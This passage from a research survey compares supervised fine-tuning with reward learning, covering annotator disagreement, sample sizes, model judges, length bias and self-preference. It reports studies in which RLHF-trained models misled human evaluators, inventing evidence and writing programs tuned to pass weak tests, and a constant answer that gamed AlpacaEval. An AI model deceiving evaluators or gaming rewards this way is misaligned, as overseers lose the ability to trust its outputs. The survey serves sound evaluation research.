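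Like DFT, PEAR reweights demonstrations without training on the model's own samples, but it also accounts for what follows each token. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3% of the logic puzzles after PEAR and reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and the same reinforcement learning.

Zhu and colleagues found a smaller reversal in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.0% with ordinary SFT and 47.0% with Proximal SFT. Afterwards, it averaged 52.4% with ordinary SFT and 53.3% with Proximal SFT. They think the order reversed because ordinary SFT makes a model too certain of its answers, which leaves GRPO with little variety to learn from.

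The reversal was much larger when Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on preferences instead of checkable answers. A model judge compared responses to the difficult requests in Arena-Hard. The ordinary SFT model had a win rate of 17.9%, and the Proximal SFT model had 11.4%. After both had the same DPO training, the ordinary SFT model rose to 26.5% and the Proximal SFT model to 36.4%, so choosing the SFT model with the higher win rate would have led to a lower win rate after DPO.

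## Studies of human annotators: who judges, how many judgments, and what they miss

When a program can't check the answers, the evidence that reward learning improves a model depends on people choosing between responses. Annotators often disagree, and collecting more judgments averages out much of that disagreement. But they also share some mistakes, such as trusting a confident answer, which more judgments don't correct.

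### Who judges

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzes MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be mild, such as a tie versus a slight preference. Still, Jha concludes that MultiPref's creators were wrong to assume that annotators within each group don't vary.

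With only two annotators per group, a split vote leaves no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, they chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on how split votes are settled. On the smaller MT-Bench dataset, the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases.

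Despite these disagreements, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. A win rate is an average, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose crowdworkers judge that a model wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and experts reverse 92 of those 1,000 verdicts. If 50 wins become losses and 42 losses become wins, the win rate falls from 60% to 59.2%. If all 92 reversals went against the model, it would fall to 50.8%.

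In MultiPref, switching from crowdworkers to experts shifted the models' win rates by amounts with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same partly through luck. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap places. If models are evenly spread over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one changes rank is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which Jha could check only on six models.

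A shift of two or three points would leave InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over its SFT baseline well above 50%, but it could reverse the order of two similar training methods. Jha suspects that differences between annotators affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual comparisons, but didn't test this. Training on thousands of comparisons should also average out some random disagreement, but not a consistent difference in taste between the people who supplied the labels and the people who will use the model.

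How far disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50% depends on how often annotators agree, which was about 73% of the time for InstructGPT. Suppose there are no ties and each annotator has the same chance q of making the majority's choice on every prompt. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 84%. If most annotators would prefer the new model's response on 70% of prompts, its win rate is 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about 64%. With a as the rate of agreement,

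win rate − 50% = (majority's win rate − 50%) × √(2a − 1)

At 73% agreement, the square root is 0.68, so the margin shrinks by about a third. Two studies can therefore report different win rates for the same improvement because one group of annotators agreed with each other more often.

### How many judgments a win rate needs

Even with suitable annotators, a win rate from a few hundred judgments may differ from 50% by chance. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives the standard formula for the number of judgments a test needs:

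n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4 × margin²)

The margin is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the bell curve and depend on the risk of error the researcher accepts. For a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, which makes the top of the fraction 7.85.

In the A/B/C example, the reward-trained policy's win rate over the SFT model was 53.9%. This is only 0.039 above an even split, so a reliable test needs about 1,300 judgments. Half that margin would require four times as many judgments.

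That calculation assumes that annotators must choose a winner. In the example, 78% of the pairs contain two equally good or equally bad answers, so most of the choices are coin tosses that add noise. A tie option removes it. The formula for any scoring rule is

n ≈ 7.85 × variance / margin²

With forced choices, the score is 1 or 0 and the variance is about 0.25. If annotators record equal pairs as ties worth half a point, only the other 22% of pairs contribute to the variance, which falls to about 0.055. The test then needs about 280 judgments.

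| How annotators treat equal pairs | Win rate | Pairs to judge | Pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| They must choose | 53.9% | about 1,300 | about 1,300 |
| They record ties, which count as half | 53.9% | about 280 | about 60 |
| They record ties, which the researcher drops | 67.6% | about 280 | about 60 |

Dropping ties makes the improvement look much larger but doesn't reduce the annotators' work. About 60 decisive judgments are enough for the higher win rate, but annotators still have to read about 280 pairs to produce them. Counting each tie as half a win shows which model is better just as well as dropping ties does. The first method gives the average result over all prompts, while the second covers only the prompts where annotators saw a difference.

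*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* overstates how many more judgments are needed when a tie counts as half a win for each model instead of being dropped. For model pairs at the tenth percentile of margins, it estimates 186 judgments with ties dropped and 300 with ties halved. Both estimates use the variance that would apply if annotators had to pick a winner. If about a fifth of the comparisons are ties, as the change in the margin suggests, the correct figure with ties halved is roughly 235 comparisons, of which 186 have a winner.

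Real annotators also use ties less often than in the A/B/C example. With the paper's median tie rate for close pairs of models, 21.1%, the number of judgments needed would fall from 1,300 to about 1,000. With the overall median of 11.4%, it would still be more than 1,100.

The paper's main data are votes from Chatbot Arena. Of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, six (18%) had win rates within ten points of 50%. The median pair of those six would need 506 decisive votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can run them, 41% of 66 model pairs were within ten points of 50%. A test that finds no difference may therefore have had too few judgments, so it doesn't show that the models are equal.

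Researchers can't always avoid this by choosing prompts more carefully. The paper proves that if the difference between two models is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing judgments among those kinds does much better than following their natural proportions. Concentrating judgments on a few kinds helps only if most of the difference is in those kinds.

The estimates come from few model pairs, and the 8.2-point margin at the tenth percentile has a confidence interval from 5.7 to 18.6. The paper also argues that curated prompts produce clearer differences than open-ended ones. Responses varied less from prompt to prompt on the curated MT-Bench, but its median margin was smaller, at 28.5 points compared with 32.1 on Chatbot Arena.

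By this formula, Cohere's 350 general prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of about 57.5%, so Command A's 50.4% against GPT-4o is consistent with a small lead for either model. If we ignore ties and treat the tests before and after polishing as independent, the 7.2-point gain on these prompts is just short of statistically significant at the 5% level, while the 16.8-point gain on code is well past it.

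### Why repeated judgments of one prompt count for less

The formula treats every judgment as independent. Ten judgments of the same two responses aren't, because all ten annotators see the same mistake or the same helpful example. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of one prompt and each prompt gets m judgments, then

effective number = total judgments / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

When two models are nearly level and annotators must choose between them, ρ equals 2a − 1, where a is again the rate of agreement. At 73% agreement, ρ is 0.46. If a researcher then collects 1,300 judgments by asking ten people about each of 130 prompts, the effective number of judgments is only about 250. Even an unlimited number of annotators couldn't raise it above about 280, because the 130 prompts would still be a small sample of what users ask.

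When estimating a win rate, it is therefore usually better to collect each additional judgment on a new prompt. Repeated judgments of the same comparison are useful for other purposes, such as measuring disagreement or finding a reliable label.

Chatbot Arena largely avoids this problem, since more than 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models appear only once. But other things can make judgments correlated, such as an ambiguous instruction or one annotator who supplies many of them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* calculates that a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% takes 1,051 independent judgments. In the extreme case where all the judgments are correlated, a correlation of 0.001 means that no number of judgments would give that 90% chance.

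### Assertive answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what a single preference score leaves out. Crowdworkers checked news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated the same responses for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the prompt did.

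The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, because refusals are easy to spot and facts take work to check. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In an earlier project, *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), workers who had passed a qualification test checked summaries for two kinds of error. Their agreement was 0.56 on whether a summary added information that wasn't in the source, but only 0.19 on whether it misstated information that was in the source. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hosking and colleagues' because the two projects used different measures of agreement.

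Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either confidently or cautiously, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the response was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgments aren't perfectly neutral, but they had more reason than the crowdworkers to look facts up.

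More assertive responses also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. A model may sound more certain when its answer is good, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. But if annotators do reward assertiveness, a reward model will learn to do so too. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways.

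### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reward learning more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter SFT models further with PPO and had people judge the versions before and after PPO without knowing which was which. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with accuracy.

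In one task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on general Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human evaluations of arguments about such questions. In the other task, APPS, the model wrote a program, and computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the code.

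| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but a developer who looked only at approval would have seen progress in all three experiments. The last column covers questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

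After reinforcement learning, the QuALITY model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. In one case it invented economic statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The APPS model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set, while the SFT model's incorrect program passed 58.3%. The worse program was more convincing because the evaluator's tests didn't expose its errors.

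Most evaluators did worse on the reward-trained model, so the result doesn't depend on a few easily misled people. They were just as careful with that model, using the full three minutes for both QuALITY models and spending slightly longer on the reward-trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540).

The problem came from the reward. For APPS, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests. This imitates human judgment fairly well, but it makes the result less surprising, since the model was directly rewarded for passing weak tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people much less often. The results are evidence against using hurried approval as the reward, not against reinforcement learning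 in general.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, found a different gap between preference and quality. They built eight simulators of US Supreme Court justices to help lawyers practice. Law students and graduate researchers in AI and law saw part of a real hearing, compared possible next remarks from a justice, and chose the more realistic one. The justices' real remarks had a win rate of 41.1%, compared with 55.6% for the best simulator's remarks.

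Since the real remarks are realistic by definition, the annotators must have been responding to something else. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they preferred in-depth legal questions to the routine comments justices sometimes make. In separate tests, the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time when an advocate abandoned their own case or deliberately provoked a justice. Annotators described one simulator as too cooperative, yet its win rate of 49.3% was also higher than the real justices'.

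The scoring rule also affected these figures. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreements between annotators as ties. When both remarks in a pair were bad, they gave neither side credit but still included the pair in the total. If they had excluded those pairs, the real justices' win rate would have been 46.6% and the best simulator's 66.0%.

### Whether time, training and tools help

More time would probably have prevented many of the errors on QuALITY. The passages average about 5,000 tokens and take about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The dataset's correct answers come from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can judge these questions much better than Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. However, the longer each judgment takes, the fewer comparisons a developer can afford.

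Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct decisions, but the error rate on APPS still rose by 14 points, even though evaluators there could run the programs. Tools that find the important test cases might help more than tools that only run the cases evaluators choose. The researchers mention programs that generate tests, models that criticize answers, debates between models, and methods that break a task into smaller questions, but note that few studies have tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors.

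Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, properly rewarded annotators, or carefully combining judgments from several annotators. Precise instructions could also help annotators tell one kind of error from another. Crowdworkers in the study marked a response as less factual when it answered the wrong prompt, even though its facts hadn't changed. But instructions can have side effects, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests.

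Voting works only if annotators' mistakes are mostly random, because when an answer fools most people, adding people makes the group more likely to be wrong. Suppose three people judge each wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each person has a 41.0% chance of accepting it, as with the SFT model on QuALITY, the group accepts it 37% of the time. After training with the task-specific reward, each person's chance rises to 65.1%, and the group accepts it 72% of the time.

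### Comparing models with professionals

Judges in OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) have more time and more relevant experience than those in most preference tests. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and may require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

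The public part of the benchmark has 220 tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation compare unlabeled work by models and professionals, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The baseline is a professional's finished work, whereas in most of the earlier experiments it was another model's output or a summary written for a different audience.

Even these experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, close to the rate for InstructGPT's contractors, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and rating scales differ. The result suggests that haste and inexperience don't explain all disagreement. Experts may value different things in a report or presentation.

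Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, had the best result in the October 2025 paper. Experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. This "wins or ties" figure counts each tie as a full success. A model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 13% and loses 52% would score 48%, but its ordinary win rate, with ties counted as half, would be 41.5%. A model exactly level with professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties, and 60% if a fifth of comparisons were ties.

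The scores also combine several kinds of quality. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A new prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout raised its win rate by five points without further training. The blinding was imperfect because experts could sometimes recognize a model by its style, and the output of xAI's Grok occasionally identified the model by name.

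Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every public task three times and had three experts judge each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, but they give less information than 1,980 independent comparisons would because they cover only 220 tasks. The tasks also come with full instructions and require no conversation with a client or colleague, so they leave out a difficult part of many jobs.

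The 47.6% figure is more than a year old and shouldn't be taken as a measure of current AI. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score when it announced the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

OpenAI still uses GDPval in research. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that larger gains on the benchmark went with faster growth in business use of the company's most capable models. For GPT-5.6, the correlation across 19 types of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation and, with only 19 departments, could easily arise by chance.

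GDPval shows how much expert time a careful comparison of SFT with reward learning would take, though it doesn't make that comparison itself. At an hour per judgment, detecting a 53.9% win rate with forced choices would take about 1,300 hours. Because expert grading is so slow, OpenAI also trained a model to grade the public tasks. Its judgments match the experts' 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and OpenAI still recommends human experts for final grading.

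## Studies of automatic judges: benchmarks that report win rates

An expert needs about an hour for each GDPval comparison. A language model can compare two chat responses in seconds, so many papers on training methods rely on win rates from a model judge. But model judges have their own biases, some of which affect comparisons between SFT and reward learning.

### How a model judge produces a win rate

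AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford University, uses the 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that the tested model and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

The judging prompt contains the instruction and the two responses, labeled m and M. It asks which response is best from a human perspective and allows only the label as an answer. A program then reads the probability the judge gave to each label:

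win rate = average, over the 805 instructions, of P(judge picks the tested model's response)

If the judge gives the tested model's label a probability of 0.7, that instruction counts as 0.7 of a win. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) defines two other figures that AlpacaEval reports: the discrete win rate, which counts each instruction as a whole win or loss, and the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length. If the judge gave a model 0.6 on every instruction, the model's ordinary win rate would be 60% and its discrete win rate 100%.

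The order of the responses also affects the verdict. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which stops this bias from favoring either model on average but adds noise to each verdict. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A response that scores 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second would get 0.6. They had models judge three pairs of responses per instruction. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, changing the order reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

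Researchers still run AlpacaEval themselves, mainly to compare training methods and often with changes. The official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, so it includes no models from 2025 or 2026. Three papers that appeared between July and October 2026 use different setups, and their win rates aren't comparable with one another. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* keeps the original judge. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, with a prompt not to favor an answer merely for being longer, and compares each model with the same model before preference training. *Less Data, Better Alignment* goes back to the much weaker text-davinci-003 as the baseline.

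### Length and the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues tested how much length matters by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. They kept the baseline's answers the same.

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
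| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers varied by more than 40 points depending on one sentence in the prompt, which is more than most differences between training methods.

To obtain the length-controlled figures, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

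log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures how good the tested model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Because tanh levels off, the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The regression estimates φ, the strength of the length effect, separately for each model. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length difference set to zero.

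Suppose a model's term is 0.2, the instruction term is zero, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96, which gives a 72% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to 0.2 and the chance of winning to 55%.

After the adjustment, one version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest. Dubois and colleagues note that this would make sense if the developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias, since AlpacaEval was an obvious target for them.

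AlpacaEval's ranking also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's judgments. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Xu and colleagues found a larger improvement, from 0.81 to 0.95, on a different set of 20 models.

### Whether length control removes real quality

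A longer answer may win because it contains something the user needed. The regression does not measure content, so it can attribute such a win to length and remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare the models as if their answers were the same length.

One of their tests shows how the regression can confuse length with quality. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most answers are unusable. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of φ, as the published version does, lowered it to 12.2%, more than three times the raw win rate.

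Whether SFT or preference training scores higher can depend on the measure. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* uses GPT-4o as the judge to compare several ways of training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a form of Nash learning that in practice runs DPO in rounds on fresh samples. The win rates below are against an older GPT-4 model.

| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length (characters) |
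|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the Instruct model | 62.2% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| SFT | 63.4% | 50.9% | 2,417 |
| Offline DPO | 54.1% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
| DNO, three rounds | 74.6% | 70.2% | 3,786 |

DNO leads on both measures. SFT beats offline DPO by nine points on the raw win rate but loses to it by more than 15 on the length-controlled one, although both columns use the same responses and verdicts. The SFT model's answers were only 11% longer on average, so a swing of nearly 25 points seems too large to be a correction for length alone. Because φ is specific to each model, it can absorb anything that varies with length in that model's answers. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the SFT data came from 2023 models, many of them probably weaker than the model being trained.

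Length doesn't always favor preference training. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, the SFT model wrote the longest responses, and its win rate fell the most under length control, by 4.6 points. Length control can also change how preference methods rank. In a table that *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* takes mostly from an earlier paper, CPO has a higher raw win rate than RRHF (36.4% vs. 31.6%) but a lower one after length control (34.1% vs. 37.9%).

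No single length adjustment suits every purpose, because users differ in how much they value detail. Reporting the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length together shows when a result depends on whether length is adjusted for. Length-controlled win rates correlate better with Chatbot Arena, which suggests that the adjustment usually removes more bias than real difference in quality when very different models are ranked. This is weaker evidence for comparisons between two versions of one model that differ only in their last stage of training.

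Changing the benchmark and the judge can matter as much. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, to retest publicly released Llama 3 8B models from an earlier study of preference training. Every preference-trained model scored below the SFT baseline, although the same models had beaten it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on MT-Bench, which uses scores instead of comparisons. The main results in *LSC-DPO* use AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench and leave out Arena-Hard, where preference training did worst.

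### Constant answers and cycles

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. A benchmark can therefore rank ordinary models much as people do and still give a useless one a high score. This matters especially for reward learning, which trains a model to raise a score.

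Xu and colleagues compared the models in four groups of three and checked, for each AlpacaEval instruction, whether the judge's verdicts formed a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they did so on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they did so on 21% to 23% of instructions in every group. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were little more consistent than chance.

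Averaged over all the instructions and both orders, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts contained no cycles among the 20 models, but milder inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

Small departures like this can change a ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only four models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models kept their place between any two rankings. Cycles on individual instructions are one possible cause. A steady model and an uneven one can also swap places when the baseline changes, and some close pairs will swap by chance.

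Changing the judging prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced the effect of order but produced more cycles, and so did allowing ties. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from better prompts as limited and proposes cleaning the data used to train judges instead.

Xu and colleagues' main remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With length control, this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, so they also propose a tournament that matches a new model with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model would need about five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agree with Chatbot Arena almost as well.

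### Single scores and direct comparisons

A judge can also score responses one at a time, and a program then compares the scores. This costs less when there are many candidates, but it often produces ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied in 66.5% of comparisons.

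Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways. Agreement here means choosing the winner indicated by the dataset's reference scores, excluding ties.

| Method | Ties | Agreement | Agreement with ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response alone | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Comparing the two directly | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

For most pairs with equal scores, the judge could detect a difference when it compared the responses directly. In 3,662 of the equally scored pairs, one response was better according to the reference. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. The figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work, since 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Direct comparison also isn't always better. When Landesberg had judges choose the best of four responses and accounted for the computing used,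 comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response alone.

A judge can look reliable overall and still be a poor source of rewards. In the same study, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts tending to get better answers than others. These differences between prompts don't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt, and GRPO removes them by subtracting each prompt's average score. Using GPT-5's scores to pick the best of four responses achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random. Landesberg tested selection, not training, but such weak rewards would presumably slow training.

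### Judges that favor their own text

The *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* from Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, warns that GPT-4 and Claude may favor models trained on their outputs. They may also favor their own outputs. Dubois and colleagues used three models to judge the same five models against a GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. But Mistral Large also scored the other models more generously than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference explains only part of the gap. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral placed GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

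Newer models do not clearly show less self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models did not show less self-preference and sometimes showed more. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. Differences in the task could explain the different results.

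A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality. The research group Epoch AI provides one by giving models tasks from its employees' own work and holding them to the standard it expects of those employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met that standard. If one of them preferred its own work to an employee's work that met the standard, the preference would be unlikely to be due to better quality.

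### When the same model supplies the reward and judges the result

Self-preference matters most here when the same model provides the training signal and then judges the results. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a response's quality and a bonus for a style the judge favors, and training raises the score by 1.0, half from quality and half from style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate over the starting model will be σ(1.0), or 73%, with that judge and σ(0.5), or 62%, with a judge that has no preference for the style. Further training may add only style, which would raise the first judge's win rate but not the second's.

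The effect can also favor SFT. If the judge wrote the demonstrations, an SFT model learns to copy the judge's style. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* cites research by Li and others (2026) on this problem, called preference leakage. They measured a judge's bias towards models trained on related data. The bias averaged about 24% when the judge had written the data itself, and 3% to 9% when another model from the same family had written it.

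In the main DNO experiments, GPT-4o wrote one of the candidate responses to each prompt and rated all of them. It also judged the final test, in which it was one of the two opponents. Because GPT-4o tends to rate its own text highly, the researchers relaxed their selection rule when a student's response beat GPT-4o's. The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 45.3% against GPT-4o, compared with 41.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

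To see how much the results depended on GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers had the larger Llama model rate the responses instead. The gain from training fell from 13.6 points to 8.4 against GPT-4o, and from 20.5 points to 9.3 against the older GPT-4 model. GPT-4o may give more accurate ratings, or it may have rewarded a style that it also favored as the judge. The experiment can't separate these explanations because GPT-4o was the judge throughout. The researchers also did not record which model wrote the extra candidate responses in the second set of runs.

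Using a separate judge reduces the problem. *Less Data, Better Alignment* selects training data with a small Qwen model and evaluates the results with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) repeats its main comparison with a second judge and with length control. Two judges may still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

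Swamy and colleagues' main comparison of online and offline DPO avoids this circularity, because people supplied the training comparisons and GPT-4o only judged the results. In their tests with narrower data and with two-word summaries, GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and also judged the results. Both versions of DPO had that advantage, so it is less likely to explain the difference between them.

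### The case for model judges

Cost is the strongest argument for model judges. According to LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0*, a full run costs under $10 and takes under three minutes. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts an average of $31 an hour to rank three research reports at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, so it cost around $25. Chat answers are much quicker to read, but AlpacaFarm showed that human judgments of them still cost far more than a model's.

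A model judge is also easier to keep constant than a group of human annotators, which changes from one study to the next. A researcher can evaluate every model with the same judge, prompt and baseline, and another laboratory can repeat the test as long as the judge remains available.

Defenders also point out that people disagree with one another nearly as often as they disagree with model judges. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the benchmark's automatic scores matched experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, while the experts matched one another 55.0% of the time. Ties were allowed, so these figures represent better agreement than the same figures would for a choice between two reports. Hwang and colleagues also collected results from other benchmarks for long research answers. On ResearchQA, the automatic judge matched people 75% of the time, and people matched one another 84% of the time.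 On OpenScholar, the rates were 50% and 68%. On DeepResearch Bench, the judge matched people slightly more often (71.3%) than they matched one another (68.4%).

Human and model judges aren't interchangeable, even when their agreement rates are similar. Random human disagreement averages out, but a model judge that favors long answers will favor them on all 805 instructions, and adding instructions only makes the biased win rate more precise. Hwang and colleagues conclude that checks against overall human preferences are best suited to ranking whole systems, and that judging a specific quality requires experts to assess it directly.

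The documentation for Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval* advises against using it in place of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, and notes that automatic judges may favor style over factual accuracy. A model judge that had no part in training is often good enough for choosing among training runs, provided the researcher also checks response length and tries a second baseline. A lead of a few points over SFT needs confirmation from people, especially if the judge also supplied the reward.

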